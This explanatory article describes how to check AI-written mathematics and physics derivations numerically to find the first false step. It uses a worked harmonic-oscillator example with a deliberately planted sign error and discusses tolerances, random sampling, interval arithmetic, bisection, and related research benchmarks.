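# Checking an AI-produced derivation numerically, line by line, to find the first false step

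## What does it mean to check a derivation numerically?

Checking a derivation numerically means substituting numbers for the symbols in its equations and seeing whether the two sides of each equation are equal. The method has a new use now that large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write long calculations in mathematics and physics. Krippendorf, Sarra and Tooby-Smith (2026), in *The Future of AI-assisted Physics*, point out that an argument generated in minutes may need days of expert scrutiny. Arithmetic is quick by comparison, and its outcome does not depend on the model's description of its own work.

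A derivation is a chain of equations that leads from something already accepted to a result. The Physics Derivation Graph, a project that records physics derivations in a form computers can process, defines one as a sequence of steps that relate expressions, each with a left side, a relation such as "=", and a right side. Here, a *line* is one displayed equation, and a *step* is the move from one line to the next. A step is valid if the new line follows from the line before it, and false otherwise. A *premise* is a starting formula or assumption that the derivation uses but does not derive. A line can be false even if the step that led to it is valid, as the example below shows.

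### A derivation with one planted error

A quantum harmonic oscillator is the quantum version of a weight on a spring. Its energy can only be ħω(n+½) for n = 0, 1, 2, ..., where ω is its angular frequency and ħ is the reduced Planck constant. In surroundings at temperature T, the probability of finding it at a given energy E is proportional to e^(−E/kT), where k is Boltzmann's constant, so high energies are unlikely at low temperatures. The derivation is meant to find the mean energy. It uses x = ħω/kT for the ratio of the energy level spacing to the thermal energy, and u for the mean energy in units of ħω.

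- Line 1: u = Σ(n+½)e^(−(n+½)x) / Σe^(−(n+½)x)
- Line 2: u = −d/dx ln[e^(−x/2)/(1−e^(−x))]
- Line 3: u = ½ + e^(−x)/(1−e^(−x))
- Line 4: u = ½ + 1/(e^x+1)
- Line 5: u = (e^x+3)/(2(e^x+1))

Line 1, the premise, is a weighted average of the levels' energies. It is the sum of each level's energy times its weight, divided by the sum of the weights, with both sums over all n from 0 upwards.

The step to line 2 relies on two facts. Differentiating e^(−(n+½)x) with respect to x brings down a factor of −(n+½), so the sum in the numerator is minus the derivative of the sum in the denominator, and their ratio is minus the derivative of the denominator's logarithm. The denominator is also a geometric series, which adds up to e^(−x/2)/(1−e^(−x)). Its logarithm is −x/2 − ln(1−e^(−x)), and minus the derivative of that is the right side of line 3.

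The step to line 4 multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by e^x, which should give 1/(e^x−1), but line 4 has a plus sign instead of the minus. Line 5 then correctly puts the two terms of line 4 over a common denominator.

A *sample point* is one choice of numbers for all the free symbols in a line. Here x is the only free symbol, and x = 1 is a convenient value, though the choice matters and the next section discusses it. At x = 1, the top sum in line 1 is 1.03818 and the bottom sum is 0.95952, so u is 1.08198. The *residual* of a line is its left side minus its right side at the sample point. Computers round, so even a true line may have a tiny residual. A check therefore needs a *tolerance*, the largest residual that still counts as agreement. For numbers rounded to five decimals, 0.0001 is a reasonable choice.

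| Line | Right side at x = 1 | Residual | Step from the line before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08198 | 0.00000 | none (premise) |
| 2 | 1.08198 | 0.00000 | valid |
| 3 | 1.08198 | 0.00000 | valid |
| 4 | 0.76894 | 0.31304 | false |
| 5 | 0.76894 | 0.31304 | valid |

Agreement among the first three lines is meaningful evidence because each is computed differently. Line 1 requires summing a series, line 2 finding the slope of a logarithm, and line 3 one exponential and one division. But agreement at one value of x is not proof. The disagreement in line 4 is a stronger result, because the equation is supposed to hold for every x, and the error at x = 1 is too large to come from rounding.

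Lines 4 and 5 are wrong by the same amount. Their right sides are equal because the algebra between them is sound. The only false step is the one from line 3 to line 4.

*Hard2Verify* (2025), a benchmark for finding mistakes in solutions to difficult mathematics problems, uses a different convention. Under its prompt, the model must also mark a step as incorrect when it is "based on errors from previous steps", so the step to line 5 would be incorrect too. Both conventions identify the same first false step, which is what matters for repairing the derivation.

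Line 1 has a residual of zero because we use it to set the value of u, so the test doesn't check the premise. In *Catch It Where It Happens*, Elimelech, Shalyt and Kaminer (2026) describe an automatic checker for equations in model-written text and warn that it can miss a mistaken premise when the calculation that follows is valid.

### Why the lines after an error look right

A language model writes a derivation as it writes any text, one token (a word, a piece of a word or a symbol) at a time. It computes which tokens are likely to come next from the text so far, adds one of them, and repeats. When it writes line 5, line 4 is part of that text in the same way as line 3. Lu, Jin and colleagues (2026) warn in *Can Theoretical Physics Research Benefit from Language Agents?* that next-token prediction can therefore lead to cascading errors in complex mathematical operations.

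Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari (2026), in *The Dichotomy Between Pattern Recognition and Step-by-Step Reasoning*, observed this under controlled conditions. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, to solve equations such as −4(2x+13) + 10 = −122. One version named each operation ("subtract 10 from both sides") and then wrote out the resulting equation. It got 97.3 percent of the answers right, against 56.4 percent for a version that gave the answer with no working. But when the first version got an equation wrong, the later equations tended to carry the mistake forward, which the paper calls drift. In another test, the researchers supplied a correct solution up to some point and then inserted an equation from a different problem. The model tended to disregard the earlier work and correctly simplify the inserted equation, which is the same relation as between lines 4 and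 5 above.

How far this applies to the best current models is less clear. The model in the experiment was tiny and trained on one kind of task, and versions that wrote out their equations less often were less accurate but more likely to recover from an error. Nadgir and colleagues found that two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B, kept roughly 90 percent of their accuracy on school-level word problems when they had access to only the question and the most recent text, about a tenth of the length of the full working. So larger models can also solve many of these problems from the question and the last few lines. Errors could therefore spread from line to line, but this result does not show how often they do.

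Errors in a derivation can be small. *C5*, a teaching module on AI and derivations for economics students, describes a minus sign that is carried through five steps and dropped on the sixth, in a line typeset exactly like the others. More capable models make fewer mistakes, and the mistakes are of different kinds. *LLMs Can Tackle High Energy Theoretical Physics, yet Gaps Remain* (2026) tested models on quantum field theory, where Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 98.7 percent. Weaker models mostly failed by applying the wrong physics. Stronger ones usually got the physics right but could still miscalculate or give a familiar textbook result instead of the one the question called for.

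Line 4 could have arisen in either of those ways. The expression 1/(e^x+1) has the form of the Fermi–Dirac distribution, a standard formula for particles such as electrons, and it appears in the same textbook chapters as the correct 1/(e^x−1). The final result also looks plausible. Line 5 gives a positive energy that rises with temperature, and near absolute zero it gives the correct value, u = ½, so a reader who checked only the cold case would not notice the error. The error becomes obvious only at high temperatures, where u levels off at 1 while the true mean energy keeps growing.

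### Detecting an error and locating it

Comparing only the first and last lines of the derivation at x = 1 is enough to detect a mistake. The premise gives 1.08198 and line 5 gives 0.76894, so there is a mistake somewhere in the four steps. Comparing every line with the premise also locates it. Line 3 still agrees with the premise and line 4 does not, so the mistake is in the step between them. This extra information hardly matters in a five-line derivation, but in one of two hundred lines it may make the difference between a repair that takes a minute and one that takes an afternoon, even with shortcuts such as bisection, which tests the middle line and then searches only the half that contains the mistake.

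Detecting an error can be useful even without locating it. In *Bethe Ansatz with a Large Language Model*, Pozsgay and Vona (2026) had ChatGPT 5.2 Pro and 5.4 Pro solve three models of spin chains (rows of interacting quantum spins) with no published solution. The solutions predict energies, and for short chains a separate program can compute the same energies directly. Mistaken equations almost always gave wrong energies, so a few randomly chosen cases were typically enough to judge a solution. But it is hard to tell from a wrong energy whether the cause is an extra minus sign or two momenta in the wrong order, both of which occurred.

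Checking only the final result can also miss errors. Pozsgay and Vona sometimes found mistakes in intermediate formulas even though the final formulas were correct. Similarly, 16.6 percent of the correct answers from the small equation-solver that wrote no intermediate equations came with incorrect reasoning. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *FaithSieve* that if a proof goes from a to b and then from b to c, showing that c follows from a does not establish either step. This may not matter much to someone who wants only the final formula, but it matters a good deal to anyone who plans to reuse an intermediate line.

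The same paper measures how much harder it is to locate an error than to detect one, at least for a model that judges by reading. Wang and colleagues collected proofs for 350 olympiad-style problems, all written by an older model, GPT-4o, and had experts mark the first erroneous step, if any, in each. They defined this as the earliest step that makes the proof mathematically unreliable. GPT-5.4 then read every proof and either passed it or named the first bad step. It correctly classified 88.29 percent of the proofs as sound or unsound, but only 72.29 percent when it also had to name the right step in the unsound ones. In the 56 proofs that make up the difference, GPT-5.4 detected an error but named the wrong step. For DeepSeek-v4-Pro the two figures were 71.14 and 48.00 percent.

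*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) treats detecting, locating and correcting an error as three abilities to measure separately. The distinction also matters when a person does the checking. In *vibe physics*, the physicist Matthew Schwartz describes needing hours to confirm which formula had made a long calculation by Claude wrong.

*PhysElite* (2026), a benchmark of olympiad-level physics problems, records the earliest step in each derivation that earns less than full marks. On average, this was step 2.48 for Claude Opus 4.6 and around step 1.4 for the weaker open models. When the first error comes that early, the rest of the derivation may be competent work on a wrong equation.

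### Simplifying, proving and rereading

A computer algebra system is software that manipulates formulas as a person would on paper. *SymPy* (2017) describes a widely used free one. Such a system can try to simplify the difference between the two sides of a line to zero. If it succeeds, the line holds for every allowed value of its symbols, not just at the sample points. But it may run for a long time or get stuck on a line that is true. For this reason, Elimelech and colleagues chose to compare numbers at sampled values, and they note that a verdict of "holds" from their checker means only numerical agreement.

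A formal proof requires much more work than a numerical check. The author writes the definitions, the claim and the argument in the language of a proof assistant such as Lean, a program that accepts the result only if it follows logically from the stated assumptions. Tooby-Smith (2026), in *Formalizing the stability of the two Higgs doublet model potential into Lean*, found an error this way in a widely cited physics paper from 2006. The 2006 paper's stability condition fails only for potentials exactly on the border between stable and unstable, so testing randomly chosen numbers would almost never reveal the error. According to Krippendorf and colleagues, a step that fills one line on paper can take a day to write in Lean, although AI tools are quickly reducing that time. The proof also covers only the formal statement, which may not express the physics its author intended.

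Asking a model to reread its work brings in no outside evidence, because the system that produced the text is also checking it. *Formula-One Prompting* (2026) instructed GPT-5 to reread the problem, look for sign errors and missing variables in its equations, and revise them if necessary. In all 200 outputs, the model marked the equations as verified and revised none. This test covered only one model on one benchmark. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) cites earlier work by Tsui on 14 open models, using errors that models can correct when the errors are presented as outside text. When the same errors were in their own output, the models failed to correct them 64.5 percent of the time on average. None of the 14 was a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering, so the rate for current systems may well be lower.

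## How is a single equation tested at sample values?

Before doing the arithmetic, which is the easy part of a numerical test, the tester has to decide how to read the equation, what kind of statement it is and which numbers to try. A poor decision can produce a *false alarm*, where a true line fails the test, or a *false pass*, where a false one passes.

### Translating the line into code

Language models usually write mathematics in LaTeX, a markup language that describes how a formula looks on the page. Testing a formula requires translating it into code that specifies what to calculate. For example, line 2 of the oscillator derivation contains e^(−x/2). If the translation loses the brackets, a program will read e^−x/2 as half of e^(−x) and calculate 1.58198 for line 2 at x = 1 instead of 1.08198. The test will then flag line 2 as false even though it is true.

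Conventions cause similar trouble. Woodward, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory*, point out that physicists use two opposite sign conventions for spacetime, and that switching between them can flip the sign of a correct result. Each problem in the paper therefore specifies its conventions. The model is also asked to give its final answer as a Python function, so nobody has to translate it into code. The intermediate lines of a derivation usually aren't written that way.

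Some lines need more than substitution. Line 1 contains two infinite sums, which a program has to cut off. The first forty terms are enough at x = 1, where the rest contribute less than 10⁻¹⁵, but at x = 0.01 they leave out two thirds of the bottom sum. Line 2 contains a derivative, which a computer algebra system can work out as a formula before any numbers go in.

Models also often write several equalities in a row. The checker by Elimelech and colleagues splits a = b = c into a = b and b = c and tests each separately.

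### Sorting the lines

An *identity* is an equation that holds for every allowed value of its symbols, such as (x+1)² = x² + 2x + 1. An equation whose two sides differ at even one allowed value is not an identity.

A definition, such as x = ħω/kT in the oscillator derivation, introduces a new name. It can't be tested numerically, because x has no other value yet. The program stores the definition and uses it to compute x later.

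It is hard to tell identities from definitions automatically. The checker built by Elimelech and colleagues skips any equation with a bare symbol on one side, which it treats as a definition, and any equation whose two sides contain different symbols. It would therefore skip all five lines of the oscillator derivation, since each has u alone on the left. Replacing u with its definition, the ratio of sums in line 1, solves this. Line 4 then equates that ratio with ½ + 1/(e^x+1), and both sides depend only on x. If the model had written the derivation as a single chain of equalities, the checker could have tested the right side of line 3 against the right side of line 4 without this substitution.

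*Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* (2025) uses a narrower checker, in which a language model picks out calculations and writes short Python tests for them. The model's instructions exclude symbolic manipulations, inequalities and approximate equations, which leaves only arithmetic with specific numbers.

To test an inequality, the program evaluates both sides and checks which is larger. One violation refutes the line, but passing at many points doesn't prove it, because a false inequality can hold over a wide range. For the oscillator, u > 1 holds at x = 0.1, 0.5 and 1 but fails for every x above 1.0986. If an inequality holds at 59 random points, one can be 95 percent confident only that it fails on less than 5 percent of the sampled range.

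### Testing a condition through its solutions

A *condition* is an equation that holds only for the values being solved for. Testing one at random numbers is pointless, because almost all of them make it false even when nothing is wrong with the equation. For example, at x = 1, the two sides of 4x + 7 = 2x − 5 are 11 and −3.

A valid step in solving an equation preserves its solutions, so those are the values to test. *Beyond the Answer Key* (Mazdarani and Toxtli, 2026) uses the equation 4x + 7 = 2x − 5 as an example. The correct working goes to 2x + 7 = −5, then to 2x = −12 and x = −6. In a faulty version, the third line is 2x = −10. The original equation's solution, −6, also satisfies the second line. In the faulty third line, it gives −12 on the left and −10 on the right, so the step to that line is false.

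The substitution has to go both ways. Putting the old line's solutions into the new line shows whether the step lost any, and putting the new line's solutions into the old line shows whether it added any. Skycak's *CheckMySteps*, a web app for algebra students, gives an example of each. Dividing x² = x by x gives x = 1, which loses the solution x = 0. Multiplying 1/x = 0 by x and concluding that x = 0 adds a solution to an equation that has none.

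A step can add a solution without being a mistake. Squaring both sides of √(x+2) = x gives x + 2 = x², whose solutions are 2 and −1. Only 2 satisfies the original equation, since at x = −1 the left side is 1 and the right side is −1. CheckMySteps requires both equations to have the same solutions, so it would reject this step. Mazdarani and Toxtli accept it as long as the derivation later substitutes every candidate into the original equation and discards the ones that fail. Their rule suits long derivations better because squaring and multiplying by an unknown are common steps, but the checker has to keep track of which candidates still need testing.

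Mazdarani and Toxtli also had three open models judge such solutions by reading them. The models wrongly rejected 75.6 to 85.3 percent of correct solutions that contained valid but unusual steps, compared with less than 8 percent of correct solutions in the usual form. The result of substituting sample values does not depend on whether a step looks familiar.

This method needs the solutions, which can be hard to find. Skycak's app solves each equation symbolically and may run out of time on equations that standard algebra cannot solve. A numerical solver can handle many of those, though it may miss some solutions. If a condition contains symbols besides x, as ax² + bx + c = 0 does, the program first chooses numbers for a, b and c, then solves for x.

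### Assumptions and sample points

An identity has to hold only for allowed values, so the program must test only those. Derivations often don't state which values are allowed. In the oscillator example, x must be positive because ħ, ω, k and T all are. At x = −1, the sums in line 1 grow without limit, while line 3 gives −1.08198. A program that tried negative values could therefore flag a correct line as false.

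Benchmark problems can state such assumptions. Shalyt, Elimelech and Kaminer (2025) tell the solver to assume that A, B, F and G are real and positive for one integral in *ASyMOB*, a collection of symbolic mathematics problems. In physics, the limits usually come from what is physically possible. Woodward and colleagues first drew their test inputs at random and often got impossible values. They then had a language model choose inputs within physical bounds, typically five per problem.

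Within the allowed range, the best values are ones at which different expressions are unlikely to be equal by coincidence. At x = 1, x and x² are equal, so a stray factor of x goes unnoticed. If a and b are both 2, then a + b, ab and a^b are all 4. Different symbols should therefore get different values, and decimals such as 1.37 are better than small whole numbers, unless the symbol stands for a whole number, as n does in line 1.

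Testing line 4 at x = 1.37 takes a few lines of code. The ratio of sums from line 1 is 0.841 and the right side of line 4 is 0.703, so the residual is 0.138. This is far above any sensible tolerance, so the verdict is "fails". If the two sides agree at every sample point, the verdict is "holds".

Sometimes the program cannot reach either verdict, such as when it divides by zero or has no definition for a function. Elimelech and colleagues give such lines a third verdict, "not evaluable", and use a fourth, "timeout", for tests that take too long. The program should not count any of these lines as true. A useful report of a failure also gives the sample point and the two values, so that anyone can repeat the calculation by hand.

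### Why a few random points are enough

If a line is false and both of its sides are polynomials, their difference is a nonzero polynomial, and the line passes only if the sample point is a root of that difference. A nonzero polynomial of degree d in one variable has at most d roots, so if the program picks x at random from a set S of |S| values, the chance of hitting a root is at most d/|S|.

The Schwartz–Zippel lemma extends this to several variables. If a polynomial of total degree d is not identically zero, and the program picks a value for each variable independently from S, the chance that the polynomial is zero at those values is at most d/|S|. The total degree is the largest sum of powers in any one term, so x²y³ has total degree 5.

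This is less obvious than the one-variable case, because a polynomial in two variables can have infinitely many roots. For example, xy is zero whenever x or y is. The proof removes one variable at a time:

- Sort the polynomial by powers of x, and let i be the highest power. The coefficient of xⁱ is a polynomial in the other variables, of degree at most d − i.
- By the result for fewer variables, this coefficient is zero with a chance of at most (d−i)/|S|.
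- If it is not zero, what remains is a polynomial of degree i in x alone, which is zero with a chance of at most i/|S|.
- The two chances add up to d/|S|.

For a polynomial of degree 20 and a million possible values, the chance of a false pass is at most 20 in a million. With two independent points, it is at most 4 in 10 billion. These limits hold for any number of variables. They require random points and exact arithmetic, which computers can do with whole numbers and fractions.

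Fractions of polynomials work in much the same way, because multiplying out the denominators turns them into polynomials. This covers lines 3 and 4 if we write y for e^x. At y = 2, line 3 gives 3/2 and line 4 gives 5/6. Both values are exact, so comparing them requires no tolerance.

That trick fails when x also appears outside the exponentials. Li and Wu (2025), in *Identity Testing for Circuits with Exponentiation Gates*, prove a similar bound for this case. It covers sums of k terms, each a polynomial times e raised to a ratio of polynomials, with whole-number coefficients and no degree above d. If such a sum is not identically zero, the probability that it is zero or undefined at a random point is at most 8dk²/|S|. Setting line 3 equal to line 4 and clearing the denominators leaves four terms of degree at most 1, so the bound is 128/|S|, or about 1 in 8,000 when S has a million values.

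Most other functions in physics formulas are analytic, meaning that a power series gives their values near any point. Mityagin shows in *The Zero Set of a Real Analytic Function* (2015) that such a function is zero only on a set of measure zero, unless it is zero everywhere. A real number picked at random from a continuous range has zero probability of being in that set. Freni, Henckel and Weichwald (2026) use this result in *Verifying formulas for interventional distributions* to test formulas in causal statistics, and prove that one random point is enough for a broad class of models, provided the computer evaluates both sides exactly.

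This guarantee doesn't cover functions defined in pieces. For example, the equation |x| = x is false in general, yet it holds for half of all real numbers. Complex roots and logarithms cause similar problems at their branch cuts, the lines where their values jump.

### What rounding hides

Computers usually store numbers in double precision, which keeps about 16 significant digits. This weakens the guarantee for analytic functions, because a small nonzero difference can look like zero. Lines 3 and 4 of the oscillator derivation, for example, differ by 2/(e^(2x)−1), which is never zero but shrinks exponentially as x grows.

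| x | Line 3 | Line 4 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10.00833 | 0.97502 | 9.03331 |
| 1 | 1.08198 | 0.76894 | 0.31304 |
| 4 | 0.51866 | 0.51799 | 0.00067 |
| 10 | 0.50005 | 0.50005 | 4.1 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 20 | 0.50000 | 0.50000 | 8.5 × 10⁻¹⁸ |

At x = 4, line 4 passes if the tolerance is 0.001. At x = 20, it passes at any workable tolerance in double precision, because neighbouring numbers just above 0.5 are about 10⁻¹⁶ apart. Line 4 therefore looks right in the cold case, where x is large.

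Adding more points from the same range is an inefficient remedy. *ERBench* (2026), a benchmark for programs that discover formulas in data, compares formulas at 1,000 random points, with each variable between −100 and 100. Suppose a checker drew x uniformly at random between 0 and 100 and used a tolerance of 10⁻⁶, Woodward and colleagues' default. Only points below about 7.25 would expose the error in line 4. A thousand points would include roughly 70 of those, but five points would include none 69 percent of the time.

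It is better to spread the points over several scales, such as one near 0.1, one near 1 and one near 10, because each scale reveals different mistakes. At x = 0.001, for instance, u is about 1,000, so a missing ½ changes it by only 0.05 percent, but near x = 10 the ½ is almost all of u.

The tolerance also has to suit the size of the numbers. An absolute tolerance, which puts a fixed limit on the residual, fails when the quantities are tiny. The energy of a molecular vibration is of the order of 10⁻²⁰ joules, so with a tolerance of 10⁻⁶ any formula for it would pass, including zero. A relative tolerance, which limits the residual as a fraction of the values being compared, avoids this problem but fails when both sides should equal zero. If rounding makes the left side 10⁻¹⁶ and the right side is exactly 0, the relative error is 100 percent. Dividing the residual by the largest single term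 in the line avoids both problems. In double precision, 10⁻⁹ is a reasonable limit for this ratio, since it leaves room for rounding errors to build up over many operations.

Large terms that appear on both sides can also hide an error. At x = 20, the ½ in lines 3 and 4 is far larger than the other terms. Subtracting it from both sides leaves fractions that differ by about 4 parts in a billion, which is easy to detect in double precision.

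Freni and colleagues give an example where no fixed tolerance works. In a chain of variables, each passes on half of its value to the next, so the effect of the first on the last halves with every link. A false formula sets this effect to zero. With 19 variables between the first and the last, the true effect is below 10⁻⁶, so the false formula passes at that tolerance. With a smaller tolerance, the same failure occurs in a longer chain. They instead pick whole numbers at random and calculate with exact fractions, which restores a guarantee of the Schwartz–Zippel kind.

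Rounding can also cause false alarms. The formulas (1 − cos x)/x² and 2 sin²(x/2)/x² are equal, but at x = 10⁻⁸ double precision gives 0 for the first and 0.5 for the second. The cosine is so close to 1 that the computer rounds it to 1, which makes the numerator 0. *ERBench*'s claim that its numerical test never rejects equivalent formulas is strictly true only without rounding.

If it is unclear whether a line is true, the best check is usually to repeat the calculation with more digits. The residual keeps shrinking if the line is true, from around 10⁻¹⁶ with 16 digits to around 10⁻³⁰ with 30, but settles at a fixed value if the line is false. At x = 20, lines 3 and 4 are indistinguishable with 16 digits, but they differ by 8.5 × 10⁻¹⁸ with both 30 and 50 digits.

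A numerical test can be much faster than a symbolic one, even with repeated calculations. In *ERBench*, a numerical comparison took 0.03 seconds on average, while using SymPy to simplify the difference or ratio of the two formulas to a constant took 2.55 seconds.

### Interval arithmetic

Interval arithmetic replaces the tolerance with guaranteed error bounds. The computer stores each number as a range that is certain to contain the true value, and every operation produces a range certain to contain the true result. Ball arithmetic is a version that stores each range as a midpoint and a radius. At x = 1, for example, it might give 1.08198 ± 0.00001 for line 3 and 0.76894 ± 0.00001 for line 4. These ranges don't overlap, so the two values cannot be equal and line 4 is false.

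The method can rarely prove that a line is true. As *Automatic asymptotics for coefficients of smooth, bivariate rational functions* (2011) explains, when two balls overlap, the numbers they enclose may be equal or different. Computing with more digits makes the balls smaller, but if the numbers are equal, the balls will overlap at every precision. Proving equality requires another method, such as exact fractions or symbolic simplification, and the proof covers only that sample point.

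Inequalities suit this method better because a whole range of inputs can be tested at once. If the output range for A lies entirely below the output range for B, then A < B for every input in the range. *A Proof of the Koumandos–Ruscheweyh Conjecture* (2026) uses this approach, dividing the possible values of its parameters into small cells and accepting a cell only if the computed range is entirely positive or a separate geometric argument covers it. One part of the proof needed 177,946 cells for a single angle.

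*Density of Binary Disc Packings* (2020) points out that a failed check of this kind does not refute the inequality, because the ranges may be too wide. The way a formula is written can widen them. If x lies between 0 and 1, interval arithmetic gives a range from −1 to 1 for x − x, because it treats the two appearances of x as unrelated. *Computer-assisted proofs in PDE* (2018) warns that rearranging a formula therefore matters much more in interval arithmetic than in ordinary arithmetic.

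The guarantee also depends on the software. *Non-Uniqueness of Weak Solutions to the Unforced Two-Dimensional Euler Equations* (2026), a proof about fluid flow, lists everything its computation relies on being correct, including the ball arithmetic in a particular version of the FLINT library and Python's integer and fraction arithmetic.

### FunGrim: testing a whole library of formulas

Johansson (2020) applied these ideas to an entire reference work, FunGrim, which is an open database of formulas for special functions, such as the Bernoulli numbers and the Lambert W function. Most of its entries are handwritten, and each stores its assumptions alongside the formula in machine-readable form.

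Johansson was strict about assumptions because computer algebra systems often ignore exceptional cases, such as x = 0 when they simplify x/x to 1. He shows that Mathematica can "prove" that e = 2 by evaluating one function at the same values through two different sequences of substitutions. Each sequence uses a rule that is valid in general, but the rules contradict each other at those values.

To test an entry, the program generates pseudorandom values that satisfy the assumptions and evaluates the formula at each one. One of Johansson's examples is √(x²) = x, with the assumption that x is real. It passes at 0, ½, √2, π and 1, then fails at −½. The formula holds for positive numbers, so the mistake is in the assumption.

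The program compares real and complex numbers with ball arithmetic, so any difference it finds between two of them is proven. It counts an undecided result as a pass. For about 30 percent of the entries, it could confirm the formula symbolically in at least one instance. In most cases, a pass meant only that the program had found no contradiction.

Testing the whole database with up to 100 instances per entry took two hours of processor time. Johansson estimates that about 75 percent of the entries were effectively testable. For the others, the program either could not find values that provably satisfied the assumptions or could not evaluate part of the formula.

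The first run found errors in 24 of the 2,618 entries:

- Four formulas were wrong. One was an inequality for the Bernoulli numbers with the wrong sign, which already fails in the simplest case, n = 0.
- Six entries had wrong assumptions. One stated that W₀(x log x) = log x holds for x from −1/e upwards, when it actually holds from 1/e upwards. At x = 0.1, for example, the left side is about −0.32 and the right side about −2.30.
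- The other 14 had incorrect metadata or badly constructed expressions.

Johansson then improved the evaluation code and found a similar number of new errors, so the first run had missed about half of the errors now known. He considers an error rate near 5 percent plausible for untested formulas that he enters by hand. In the first run, more of the errors were in the assumptions than in the formulas, even though a specialist had written out the assumptions for every entry. For a model's derivation, the person checking often has to supply the assumptions, and a mistake in them can make a correct line look false.

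## How do you find the first false line?

Many derivations are a single chain of equal expressions, E₀ = E₁ = ... = Eₙ. In the oscillator derivation, E₀ to E₄ are the right sides of lines 1 to 5. Once a program has evaluated the expressions at a sample point, it can compare each one with the expression before it (an *adjacent check*) or with E₀ (a *check against the start*).

Both checks find the same first fault. Every expression before the first false step equals E₀, so the first expression that differs from its predecessor is also the first that differs from E₀. The checks can disagree on later lines. In the oscillator derivation, only the step to line 4 fails the adjacent check, but lines 4 and 5 both fail the check against E₀. The adjacent check therefore shows which steps need repair, while finding the lines that are safe to reuse requires the check against E₀.

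### Bisection

A full sweep of a 64-step chain takes 65 evaluations, one for each expression. Bisection takes about 8:

1. Evaluate E₀ and Eₙ. If they agree, stop, because there is no discrepancy to trace.
2. If they disagree, mark E₀ as good and Eₙ as bad.
3. Evaluate the expression halfway between the two marks. If it agrees with E₀, move the good mark there. Otherwise, move the bad mark there.
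4. Repeat step 3 until the marks are next to each other. The step between them is false.

Each round halves the number of steps between the marks, so a chain of 64 steps takes six rounds, plus the two evaluations at the ends. A chain of 1,024 steps takes 12 evaluations instead of the 1,025 needed to evaluate every line.

For the oscillator at x = 1, line 1 gives 1.08198 but line 5 gives 0.76894. Line 3, in the middle, gives 1.08198 and becomes the new good mark. Line 4 gives 0.76894 and becomes the new bad mark. The marks are now next to each other, so the step from line 3 to line 4 is false. The search evaluated four of the five lines, skipping only line 2.

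### What bisection guarantees

Throughout the search, the expression at the good mark has the same value as E₀ and the one at the bad mark has a different value. When the marks are on neighbouring expressions, the step between them must be false because their values differ. This is true however many errors the chain contains, as long as the evaluations are accurate.

But the step that bisection finds may not be the first false one. Any errors before the good mark must have cancelled each other, since the expression there still equals E₀. For example, a chain of eight steps might have a sign error in step 2, another in step 3 that undoes it, and an unrelated error in step 7. Bisection evaluates E₄ and E₆, which both equal E₀. It then finds that E₇ differs, so it ends at step 7. If someone repairs only that step, the two ends of the chain agree even though steps 2 and 3 are still false.

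The same problem arises in Git, software that records every version of a program's code. Its bisect command looks for the change that introduced a bug, assuming that there is only one such change and that every later version has the bug. The documentation describes a case where this fails. Someone introduces a bug, the project splits into two branches, and someone fixes the bug on only one of them. If the search assumes that everything leading up to the fixed version was good, it will wrongly identify the first change on the other branch as the source of the bug. Git therefore tests the version where the branches split before it starts bisecting.

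With two errors that cancel, bisection may not even start. Suppose the oscillator derivation had continued differently after line 3:

- Line 3: u = ½ + e^(−x)/(1−e^(−x))
- Line 4: u = ½ + 1/(e^x+1)
- Line 5: u = ½ + 1/(e^x−1)
- Line 6: u = (e^x+1)/(2(e^x−1))

The step to line 4 turns a minus into a plus, and the step to line 5 turns it back. At x = 1, lines 3 to 6 give 1.08198, 0.76894, 1.08198 and 1.08198. The last line is correct, so it agrees with the premise at every allowed x, and comparing only those two lines would miss both errors. Checking every step finds them. A model could plausibly write this derivation because line 6 is a standard textbook formula, and the model may return to it after a slip.

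Errors that cancel at only one value of x are easier to catch, because checking a second value exposes them. A sign error can also leave the final result correct without a second mistake to cancel it. In quantum mechanics, the probability of an outcome is the squared magnitude of a number called the amplitude, so an amplitude with the wrong overall sign still gives the right probability.

### Right answers with false steps

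Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, looked for false steps in 237 solutions by GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to 79 hard physics questions. They found that 107 of the solutions contained at least one false step, and that 24 of those 107 still had the correct final answer. Comparing only the final answers with a trusted key would have missed those 24, more than a fifth of the flawed solutions.

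Most of those 24 errors did not affect the main argument. Eight were in exploratory work or in passages that the model later corrected, seven were in side remarks, and seven were slips in arithmetic or algebra that made no difference to what the question asked. Only two solutions lacked a valid argument for their answer. In one of them, the model had to count the eigenvalues below 14 and wrongly assumed that two of them were equal. The count was still right because both eigenvalues, about 11.79 and 11.85, are below 14. Computing them numerically would have exposed the false claim.

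Yeadon and colleagues also asked eight models to find the first false step by reading. On average, the models named the right step in 26 percent of the flawed solutions, and in 38 percent when they were given the correct answer. With the answer, they overlooked fewer flawed solutions (16.5 percent instead of 38.3) but more often named a step that came too late (34.7 percent instead of 20.9).

People also find it hard to locate the first false step. In a pilot study, pairs of annotators agreed 86 percent of the time on whether a solution contained an error, but only 43 percent of the time on the exact step. Part of the difficulty is that a written argument can go wrong gradually. The first line whose value changes in a chain of equations is much more clearly defined.

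Mazdarani and Toxtli built a benchmark of worked solutions to equations of the form ax + b = cx + d. Each solution is either correct, wrong from some step to the end, or "tricky", meaning that it has a deliberate false step but a correct final answer. In the tricky version of the earlier example, 4x + 7 = 2x − 5, the false line 2x = −10 is followed by the correct answer, x = −6. Substituting −6 into every line finds the error, but checking only the first and last lines does not.

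The models had to give the exact position of the first invalid step, which a program had found using exact arithmetic. The benchmark has 360 tricky solutions that follow the usual method and another 360 that include valid but unusual steps, such as doubling both sides for no apparent reason.

| Model | First invalid step found, usual method | First invalid step found, unusual steps |
|---|---|---|
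| GPT-OSS 20B | 98.1% | 24.4% |
| Qwen3-14B | 81.9% | 9.2% |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 98.3% | 21.7% |

Taking a majority vote over seven attempts lowered the results on unusual solutions even further, to 3 percent for GPT-OSS 20B and zero for the other two. Voting helps when mistakes are random, but these models kept making the same ones. But after training on similar examples with explanations written by a larger model, Phi-4-Reasoning found 96.1 percent of the errors in unusual tricky solutions. All three are small open models, so the results are weak evidence about the best current systems.

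### Derivations with branches

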